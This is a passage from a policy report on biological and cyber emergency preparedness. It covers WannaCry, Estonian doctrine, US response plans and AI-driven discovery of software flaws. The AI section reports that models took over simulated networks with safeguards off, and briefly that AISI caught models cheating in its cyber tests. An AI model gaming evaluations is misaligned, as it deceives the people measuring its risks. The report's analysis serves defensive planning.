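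These plans are part of a new "strategic approach to biosurveillance" in the July 2026 report. Its main commitments are to focus new effort on methods that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, to share data between departments by default, and to run laboratories and sampling teams as national rather than departmental resources. The government also admits that it has often been too cautious about using new technology. The results appear on the Biothreats Radar, a system used by 14 departments and agencies. Officials tested the radar in Exercise Pegasus and then relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026, so there is better evidence for it than for most of the strategy.

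In the United States, the CDC collects wastewater data from state and local programmes, and the Department of Homeland Security set up an air-sampling programme called BioWatch in 2003. BioWatch staff had to collect filters and take them to a laboratory, so a result could take 12 to 36 hours. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that Covid-19 exposed failures in American biological monitoring, and that monitoring systems should run continuously instead of starting up in a crisis.

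AI may also help detect and prepare for outbreaks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes models that identify pathogens in sequencing data, choose better places to sample wastewater, and predict which mutations might let a virus escape immunity. But gaps in their data can cause these models to miss an outbreak, for example if few samples come from rural areas or a reference database lacks the relevant family of viruses. An AI alert alone justifies sending samples to a laboratory and investigators to the hospital, but not closing a city.

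### Finding out who did it

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was deliberate and who was behind it. Scientists compare the pathogen's genome with known strains and look for signs that someone altered it or grew it in a laboratory. Investigators combine this with police evidence such as purchases, travel and messages. American DNA suppliers must keep records for eight years, which could help investigators trace an order that screening missed. An AI company's logs of what a customer asked its model could also help.

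The science of tracing a biological attack to its source can be slow and inconclusive. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took until 2010 to close the case. It concluded that a government scientist, who had died two years earlier, had sent the letters. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

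Britain's Ministry of Defence leads on microbial forensics, and its laboratory at Porton Down runs a consortium of laboratories for this work. In the past year the consortium gave all its members a first shared analysis tool, drafted procedures for handling evidence, and held a computer-based exercise with Canada on detecting genetic engineering. The UK government does not expect to declare an initial operating capability until 2027, so if the three-city attack happened now, Britain's capable scientists would have to respond without a finished system.

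In one recent success, Britain worked with Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands to identify the toxin epibatidine in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and publicly blamed Russia for the poisoning. This shows that allied laboratories can identify a rare poison and that governments will act on the result. It is weaker evidence that they could trace an engineered virus, which may carry no clear mark of its maker. The announcement also came more than a year after Navalny's death, too late to have guided an emergency response. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues value attribution as a deterrent, and late attribution can still deter, at least against governments that fear sanctions or retaliation.

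### Vaccines, drugs and what protects people until they arrive

Britain's health department and UKHSA share the task of preparing tests, treatments and vaccines. They are working towards the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having all three ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, so meeting the goal would cut that time by more than two-thirds.

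Even 100 days is a long time in a fast outbreak. If infections doubled every week and nothing slowed the spread, 100 infections would become about two million by the hundredth day. Making enough doses and giving them to people would take even longer.

Much of the spending is on facilities that the country can use every day and redirect in an emergency. Moderna opened a centre at Harwell in September 2025 that can research, test and manufacture mRNA vaccines. These vaccines suit emergencies because a manufacturer can change their genetic instructions without rebuilding the production process. A new testing laboratory, Amplify, will be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours once it is fully working. The UK government also counts £606 million a year of health research funding towards the mission, but that money supports the country's research system in general.

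The US health department pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, and it maintains the Strategic National Stockpile. In August 2025 it announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying it preferred other types of vaccine. Reducing mRNA work seems unlikely to make the 100-day goal easier to reach, even if those other types have merit.

Until a vaccine is available, masks and other protective equipment can provide a barrier against infection if hospitals have enough and staff know how to wear them. Britain is refilling its stockpiles, arranging contracts for more, and revising its distribution plans.

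Cleaner indoor air would protect people who are not wearing masks, including those who do not yet know about an outbreak. Ventilation removes contaminated air, filters trap particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate microbes. However, building owners have to install these systems in advance, and they help only against airborne diseases. In 2023 the CDC advised aiming for at least five changes of clean air an hour in occupied rooms. The EPA gives advice on indoor air but does not regulate it.

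None of the outcomes in the British strategy addresses indoor air. The closest measure is a £2 million innovation competition that includes "non-pharmaceutical protective systems" as one of three themes. The government has announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity laboratories. Laboratories are expensive and serve a different purpose, but the gap still seems too wide, because cleaner air would start to protect people before anyone had detected an attack.

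### Where pandemic plans cover an attack and where they do not

Governments sometimes justify pandemic spending by saying that it also prepares them for biological weapons, and to a large extent it does. A patient needs the same intensive care bed whether the infection came from a bat or a laboratory, and the same sequencing machines, vaccine factories and mask stockpiles are useful in both cases. In 王's report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness whatever the origin of the next pandemic. Since natural outbreaks are certain to happen and large biological attacks have been very rare, this shared equipment will probably do the most good against natural disease.

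The argument is weaker when several places are attacked at once. A natural outbreak usually starts in one area, which gives others time to prepare and to lend staff. In the three-city case, each city would need help in the same week, and contact tracers could search for a traveller linking the cities when there was none. Decontamination capacity could also run short. The British strategy aims only to be able to clean up after a "small or medium-scale incident", and the environment department has so far demonstrated an initial version of that capability.

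An engineered agent would undermine plans that rely on experience of known diseases. Officials normally use past outbreaks to estimate how long people are infectious, which drugs will work and whether a stockpiled vaccine will protect them, but they might have to discard those estimates. The plans that Britain is preparing for each route of transmission should work better against such an agent.

Treating the outbreak as a crime creates conflicts between police, doctors and building owners. Doctors want to share samples and data widely, and building owners want contaminated rooms cleaned, but police need to preserve evidence, record everyone who handles it and keep some facts from the suspect. Health officials may also not realise that there has been a crime. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately infected 751 people with salmonella. Health investigators first blamed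 poor hygiene among food workers, and the deliberate cause was discovered only about a year later, during a criminal investigation of the group.

Exercise Pegasus did not test most of this, because its enterovirus was natural. Counter-terrorism police and the Ministry of Defence held a separate exercise in eastern England that tested the region's police and specialist responders on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The UK government plans to hold three exercises by mid-2027: a tabletop exercise on a deliberate biological release, one for police, military and other departments, and one on whether the health system can cope with such an incident. At least one of these should test what happens when doctors and detectives need the same samples.

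Combining the two kinds of preparation can also lead an organisation to neglect one of them. Mauroni (2026), in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, praises the British strategy for its clear language and achievable objectives, but objects when American military units for chemical and biological defence take on public health work and neglect their original job. A health agency could also neglect preparation for an attack by spending its whole biosecurity budget on seasonal disease, which returns every winter, and putting off the forensic laboratories.

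## Lessons from the WannaCry and Estonian cyberattacks

Cyberattacks leave less time to respond than outbreaks do. On Friday 12 May 2017, the WannaCry attack reached NHS hospitals across England within hours. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The attack did not specifically target the NHS, but it tested the health service's cyber response plan.

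### WannaCry and the unrehearsed plan

*Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. The program locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts and 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but still had problems. Some had shut down their email and other systems because no central advice had reached them in time, while others could not open records they shared with an infected trust.

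NHS England, which runs the health service, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five trusts had to divert ambulances. No trust reported harm to a patient, though NHS England did not record how many patients the five emergency departments diverted.

The trusts could have prevented this. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, and NHS Digital, then the service's technology agency, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to apply it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer updated, and some of that was inside scanners that hospitals could not patch themselves. Even so, trusts could have protected themselves by isolating those machines or managing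 their firewalls properly.

The alerts achieved little because nobody checked whether trusts had acted on them. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts that had volunteered, and all of them had failed, but it had no power to order improvements. As with the forgotten actions from Exercise Alice, officials knew about the weakness well before the emergency.

The health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but it had not tested the plan locally. Trusts began reporting problems in the late morning, some to NHS England, some to NHS Digital and some to the police. NHS England's emergency team first heard at 1:06 pm and declared a major incident at 4 pm. Officials did not settle that NHS England would lead until 6:45 pm. The department normally led on cyber matters and NHS England on operational emergencies, and WannaCry was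 both. Many trusts had no working email by then, so staff used telephones and WhatsApp. NHS England's IT team had no on-call arrangements, and its staff came in voluntarily.

Luck then limited the damage. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. A security researcher registered it to track the infections and found that the program stopped locking files once it could reach the address. The National Audit Office later counted 21 more trusts whose systems had tried to contact the address but had not been locked, and some of them had probably been infected after the researcher disabled WannaCry. The attack also came on a Friday, when most GP practices were about to close for the weekend. By Sunday evening, 44% of practices had applied the necessary patches.

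NHS England ended the emergency a week after it began. That was a respectable recovery, but it is weak evidence that the plan worked, because the researcher who stopped WannaCry from spreading was not part of the plan. NHS Digital later built an online system for checking that trusts had acted on its alerts, which addressed the main failure of 2017. The system offered less protection against attacks on suppliers. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

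### What Estonia built after 2007

In April 2007, ten years before WannaCry, Estonia faced a broader but less destructive attack after its government moved a Soviet-era war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Attackers used networks of computers to flood government websites, banks and news outlets with fake traffic for weeks, as QOSHE's *Which countries are best-placed to resist state-supported cyber-attacks?* (2026) recounts. According to *Cyber Defence in CEE*, an unsigned online account, the traffic overwhelmed parliament's email servers and took Hansabank, one of the largest banks in the Baltic region, offline for over an hour. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

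Estonia already had digital identity cards and a secure system for exchanging government data before the attack, but it added a great deal of protection afterwards. NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn in 2008, which now runs a large annual exercise called Locked Shields. Volunteers formed a cyber unit within the national defence league. The government stores copies of important registers in Luxembourg under a treaty, so that it could still prove who owns what if it lost its data centres at home. According to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030*, Estonia also created a cyber reserve in 2022 and wants operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual controls in case their computers fail.

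Two later events tested parts of this system. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chip used in national identity cards, and the government suspended the digital certificates on about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Public services kept running because people could prove their identity in other ways, such as with their mobile phones. In August 2022 the government removed a Soviet tank monument, and pro-Russian hackers again flooded Estonian websites with traffic. Luukas Ilves, then a senior official for digital affairs, called it the most extensive attack since 2007 and reported that it had gone largely unnoticed in the country. The 2022 attack is good evidence that Estonia can now withstand floods of traffic, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand attacks that erase data or damage equipment.

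### The Estonian doctrine of 2026

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) gives advice to other governments based on this experience. Its ten authors include the head of Estonia's cyber security agency, two senior ministry officials, two bank employees and a professor. Two others, including the lead author, work for Nortal, a technology company that sells digital systems to governments.

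Because AI makes attacks cheap to repeat, an attacker can fail most of the time and keep trying. A defender has to protect every way in and cannot tolerate many errors, because a false alarm might cut off a hospital. The paper concludes that a state that protects everything equally will protect nothing well, and that it should accept that some attacks will succeed and aim to keep incidents from becoming national crises.

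The first of their six policies is to choose the functions that must not fail, which they call the "Minimum Viable State". A function qualifies only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something such as life, public order or the payment system, and no reduced service would be acceptable. They would write the list into law, limit its length, and place all other functions in two lower tiers.

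| Tier | Examples | Tolerable disruption | What the state requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population register, power and water controls, hospital systems, emergency lines, core payments | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and a rehearsed fallback |
| Essential services | Tax, benefits, customs, ports, large banks | Hours to days | Audits required by law and published recovery targets |
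| Wider economy | Small firms, council back offices | Longer, within limits | Basic security, enforced through purchasing rules, insurance and consumer law |

For each function in the top tier, officials would record what it depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it if the supplier failed. They would then practise using the replacement, because the proposal describes an untried fallback as merely "a hope". The weak point is the limit on the length of the top tier, since its examples already cover much of what a modern state does and ministries would have good reason to argue for adding their own systems.

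The second policy protects the "National Trust Backbone", the shared services that let people check whether a person, signature or record is genuine. It has six layers: digital identity, signatures, official registers, data exchange, audit logs and protected hosting. In the hospital fraud described earlier, a clerk with access to such services could reject a letter that lacked the supplier's valid digital signature, however convincing its wording.

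Relying on shared services also gives attackers a more valuable target. Raieste and colleagues therefore want several means of identification built on different technologies, and separate registers, so that no single break-in can disable more than one layer. Their best evidence is the 2017 identity card flaw.

The third policy is enforceable standards. Regulated organisations would have to adopt a short list of security measures, and independent auditors would check the most important systems. A regulator could suspend an unsafe system or force its operator to switch to a fallback, as an aviation authority can ground aircraft. NHS Digital had no such power in 2017. But suspending a hospital's records system could harm patients, so the regulator could safely do this only if the hospital had already practised working without the system.

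The other three policies concern speed, people and public trust:

- **Defend at machine speed.** Defenders get legal authority to act before an attack begins, along with a continuously updated map of the country's digital systems.
- **Mobilise the country.** The government plans for security professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens as one workforce, as the Nordic countries do for military defence.
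- **Tell the truth first.** Public bodies disclose serious incidents within 24 hours through official channels that people already know, so that rumours have less time to spread.

The paper gives examples for many of these proposals but does not estimate how much each would reduce harm or cost. Estonia does not yet meet its own standard, since Digital Watch reports that 40% of its online public services rely on outdated systems. Part of Nortal's business is replacing old government systems. This interest does not make the advice wrong, and officials and bankers also signed it, but another government would want independent cost estimates before following it. A country without a widely used digital identity would have to build one before much of the second policy could work.

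### Who does what in an American cyber emergency

The United States has a clearer answer to who is responsible in a cyber incident, the question that held up the NHS until 6:45 pm. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, names the responsible federal agencies. According to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, Obama's homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said the directive would help companies and citizens who asked "who do I call for help?" The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published later that year, sets out how the agencies work together on three jobs at the same time.

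| Job | Lead | What it could involve if ransomware hit hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the victim | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Finding infected machines, advising on repairs, warning other hospitals |
| Pursuing the attacker | FBI and Justice Department | Collecting evidence, tracing payments, seizing servers |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Working out who is behind the attack and what they may do next |

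The victim of a cyberattack handles its own recovery. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) notes that the federal government typically plays no role in recovery when the victim is a private organisation. A federal agency that is attacked has to lead and pay for its own response.

After a cyberattack, as after a biological attack, recovery can conflict with the investigation. A hospital may want to wipe its infected machines before the FBI has copied them. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) describes a Cyber Response Group, chaired by a presidential adviser, that coordinates policy. Below it, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings together CISA, the FBI, intelligence officials and the agencies responsible for the affected industries. If they cannot agree, they can take the dispute to the Cyber Response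 Group. Each job has a clear leader, but no agency commands the whole response.

Officials grade incidents from zero to five. Under the draft, the plan applies from level two, and an incident at level three or above counts as significant and may lead officials to convene the coordination group. Level five, or "black", means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

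The plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, including the companies that own much of the country's critical infrastructure. It also covers only the computer side of an emergency. If ransomware closed 50 hospitals, CISA could help restore their networks under the plan, but officials would need other plans to find beds for the patients.

The published plan is also old. It predates CISA, which Congress created in 2018 (Federal News Network, *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents*, 2024). CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. In late November 2026, Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still described the 2016 plan as the country's framework and the update as a draft, 21 months after the comment period closed.

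CISA may also struggle to do its part. In October 2026, it was still recovering from major staff cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). In July, CISA admitted that it had "missed" an opportunity to prepare for a security incident and had to write its response plan during the incident, according to *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026). *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has since given its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. This guidance should help with briefings, but it does not replace a finished national plan.

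### When attacks move faster than meetings

WannaCry could copy itself from one computer to the next. An intruder working by hand has to look around first, and that delay used to give defenders more time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks it as "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. The average for criminal intrusions fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 minutes in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), and to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. In another, the intruder began taking data within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

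CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its averages cover only the intrusions it observed. The trend is probably real, but AI is unlikely to explain all of it. Most of the decline since 2021 had happened by 2024, a year before Anthropic disclosed the first reported case of an AI system running much of an espionage campaign.

A committee is too slow to make the first decisions in an incident, whatever the cause. During WannaCry in 2017, NHS England declared a major incident almost three hours after the first notification, and officials needed nearly three more hours to settle who was in charge. At the average speed of intruders in 2025, an attacker would have reached a second system before most of those officials could have joined a call.

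Raieste and colleagues would therefore give defenders the authority to act in advance. A law would set out the conditions, limit this authority to systems within the country, and let courts review each use afterwards. AI tools could contain minor incidents under preset rules without a person approving each step.

It is difficult to decide which actions count as minor. A clerk loses an hour if software wrongly disconnects their laptop, but doctors may lose test results in the middle of treatment if it wrongly disconnects a hospital. In 2017, uninfected trusts disrupted their own services by shutting down their systems as a precaution. A sensible rule would let software isolate single machines at once but leave the decision to disconnect a whole hospital to a named person on duty, who has written criteria and can decide within minutes. That person also needs a way to reach other hospitals when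 email is down.

Meetings would still matter later in an emergency. WannaCry lasted a week, and officials had to move patients, send technicians to hospitals and get GP practices ready for Monday. A body like the American coordination group suits that work. Exercises should test both the immediate response and the later coordination, for instance by starting without warning on a Saturday night, turning off email, and timing how long the duty officer takes to isolate a hospital network.

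Some attacks will finish before anyone can respond, which makes offline backups, practised paper procedures and prompt patching more important. The trusts that WannaCry infected had eight weeks to patch between NHS Digital's first alert and the attack. Few defenders now seem to get that long. Raieste and colleagues cite figures from the security company Mandiant that put the average time from disclosure to attack, for widely exploited flaws, at about two months in 2018 and 2019 but only five days in 2023.

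## Protecting critical infrastructure when AI finds software flaws in bulk

Defenders now have many more flaws to patch and less time to patch each one. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged it too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. Participants included Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), Amazon's cloud business, and the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

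When AI models find thousands of flaws in software that hospitals, banks and water companies use, a government faces an emergency before any damage is done. WannaCry, by contrast, began with an attack, and its victims could see the damage within hours. Each flaw the models find does no damage until an attacker finds it too, and the government has to get the flaws fixed before then, mostly in systems it does not own.

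### What the models can do

An attacker must be able to discover a flaw and to exploit it to do something the system's owner did not intend. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at these two skills separately in June 2026. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13).

The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already run other AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four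 false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This dispute matters less to an emergency planner than the totals, because the extra flaws need fixing whether a better model or a bigger budget found them.

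AISI has tested models on something closer to a whole attack. It builds simulated networks, gives a model access to one, and records whether the model can take over the network without human help.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | None |
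| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy: a company with stronger security | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Taking over the first of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish it, The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The May results, from a later AISI post that Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, include the first success by any model against Cooling Tower. The April version had got stuck in the office part of that network, before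 reaching the industrial equipment.

The December test was much harder. AISI had planted a route through the earlier company network but not through Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

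The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would restrict an ordinary customer, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The April tests also favoured the models, because setting off an alarm carried no penalty. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, another reason not to rely too heavily on any single score. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "elite" category.

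The AISI tests are strong evidence that a model can take over an unmonitored network, but weaker evidence about networks with a good security team. Many small hospitals and water companies leave their networks unmonitored, at least at night.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program that 400 water companies use to adjust their pumps remotely. Finding such flaws is now the quick part of securing these systems. Epoch AI reported Palo Alto Networks' claim that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

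Next, someone has to validate the flaw by checking that it is real and that an attacker could reach it. Automated tools often rate a flaw as serious without considering the system around it. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AI agent checked 9,967 findings rated as serious in cloud systems and re-graded 75% of them, generally downwards. About half of the agent's verdicts relied on evidence from outside the component that the tool had flagged. In the water example, the flaw would be much less urgent if every company had already put the program behind a separate, well-protected login.

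The finder then reports the flaw privately to the program's maker and agrees to keep it secret, often for 90 days, while the maker prepares a patch. Several finders using similar models may report the same flaw, and the maker has to read every report. This is a heavy burden for the maintainers of open-source programs, who may be a few volunteers working in their spare time.

Software makers seem to be keeping up surprisingly well. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

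But a finished patch protects each of the 400 water companies only once that company installs it. Publishing the patch can increase the danger to a company that waits, because attackers can study the patch's changes to find the flaw. Colleen Ferranti, an FBI official, told a conference in September that organisations now had to patch continuously instead of once a quarter, starting with the greatest risks (reported in Starks (2026), *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC wanted patches installed within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

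Backlogs therefore form at two stages, validation and installation. A small number of experts must sort through the flaws that models report. AI can shorten this backlog by demonstrating a working exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. Thousands of organisations must then each find a technician and a safe time to install the fix. The installation backlog is probably longer, and better models do much less to shorten it.

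### The American clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president, as well as CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part in the clearinghouse voluntarily.

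Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that companies do not all scan the same code. It also finds and validates flaws itself, decides which repairs come first, and coordinates the distribution of patches. In the water example, it could merge twenty reports of the same flaw into one, tell the software's maker that 400 utilities depend on the program, and notify those utilities when the patch is ready. But section 2(d) gives it no power to make the utilities install the patch.

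The deadline for the clearinghouse was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The administration announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury makes sense for banks, which it already works with closely. It is a less natural choice for hospitals and water companies, which would turn to CISA for help after an attack, so a utility could receive its warning through one department and its emergency help through another.

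The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect flaws from several industries, rank them and coordinate checks on them, with open-source developers among the participants, but it gave no figures. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Gold Eagle Initiative*, noted that the system was not open to the public and that outsiders could not yet tell how it would work. The administration does not appear to have published any results since. Withholding lists of unpatched flaws might be reasonable, but the administration could safely publish summary figures, such as the number of flaws received and the typical number of days until operators in each industry had installed the patch. Without such figures, there is no evidence that Gold Eagle has sped up repairs.

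There is still a good case for a central hub like the one in the order. A month before the order, Rosen and Covino argued in *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that restricting access to a model, as Anthropic had done, gives defenders an advantage only if agencies also share information well enough for timely patching. They also wanted a central hub, but under the Director of National Intelligence.

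### The British pilots

Britain started on a smaller scale, by searching code its government had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint unit of the NCSC and the science and technology department, invited teams from nine government organisations to weekly sessions where they searched the code with frontier models. The centre let each team build its own method.

One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn. Each agent challenged the work of the one before, and a person checked every line of anything the agents escalated. Another team ran traditional scanning tools and then had models investigate the results. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model.

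The teams made 407 findings in a month, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Some would have let an outsider get past a login or run programs on government computers. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding.

That price excludes staff, who were harder to find. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that poorly targeted searches created extra work for overstretched security teams. It also found that many leading models performed about equally well once a team had broken the task into small, well-defined steps. If that holds elsewhere, governments could make more progress by training people to check and repair flaws than by waiting for the newest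 model.

By October, two pilots had identified and fixed over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and the government planned to extend the programme, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Because these were only potential vulnerabilities, the count probably includes many flaws that no attacker could have used. In the first pilot, other safeguards already covered some of the findings, and departments prioritised the serious ones they judged exploitable.

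Even so, Britain has published better evidence than the United States has for Gold Eagle. It reported what its teams searched, what they found, what it cost and what they did about the worst cases. But it also chose an easier task, because the departments owned the code and could repair it themselves, whereas a hospital cannot rewrite the software in a scanner it bought from a manufacturer. The next phase, which covers code the government has not published, should be a harder test, and a pilot with a few hospitals and their suppliers would be harder still.

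### Why power, water and hospitals fall behind

Operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches, is much harder to patch than an office laptop, which a worker can restart at lunchtime. A water company may have to stop pumping first, and a nuclear power station may wait for its next refuelling, which typically comes every 18 to 24 months. Engineers also have to check that the patched computer still controls the machine correctly, because a small change in timing could damage the machine.

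Much of the equipment is also old. Operators buy turbines and pumps to last for decades, and the controllers may still be in use after the companies that wrote their software have closed. Hospitals have the same problem with medical devices, such as the scanners running Windows XP that they could not patch themselves before WannaCry. Horne's agency, the NCSC, blames such weaknesses on years of buying "tech on the cheap" and expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

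In November, Geller (2026) reported in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that AI is also finding flaws in internet-connected devices, including some that matter to critical infrastructure. Such devices are often hard to update, so a good search can produce a long list of flaws that nobody will fix soon.

Small operators have the fewest people to install patches. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and over 90% serve 10,000 people or fewer. Many have no full-time security specialist. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, then withdrew the instruction after three states and two industry associations sued. Executive Order 14409 tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But a water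 company with one overworked technician needs someone to install patches more than it needs help identifying additional ones.

Industry has made similar proposals. The OT Cyber Coalition is an American industry body whose members include companies that sell security products for operational technology. It held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security business, and in November published 18 recommendations in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The paper groups them into better basic security, AI-based defences for operational technology, and resilience during disruption, and argues that keeping services running should become a central aim of American AI security policy. The coalition's members would profit from some of this spending, so a government should get independent advice on which products to buy. The resilience recommendations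 are the hardest to dismiss as a sales pitch, because a utility that can keep the water flowing without its computers has time to wait for a patch.

An operator can also remove equipment from the public internet. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, argues that control systems cannot meet a three-day patching deadline and that internet exposure is the one thing their owners can change on their own timetable. In the earlier example, a water company that cannot patch its pump software until spring could disconnect remote access today. Its technicians would then have to drive to the pumping station to change a setting. The extra travel would burden a small company, but for most it is probably better than leaving a known flaw open to anyone all winter.

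### When the repair causes the failure

Patching faster also means making more mistakes. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage, but the Director of National Intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

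Officials have tied only one outage that week to hurried patching, and it would be wrong to blame the grounded flights on it. One case is still enough to take the danger seriously, given how much damage a bad update can do. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update that was routine and not particularly rushed crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, roughly 40 times as many as WannaCry infected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

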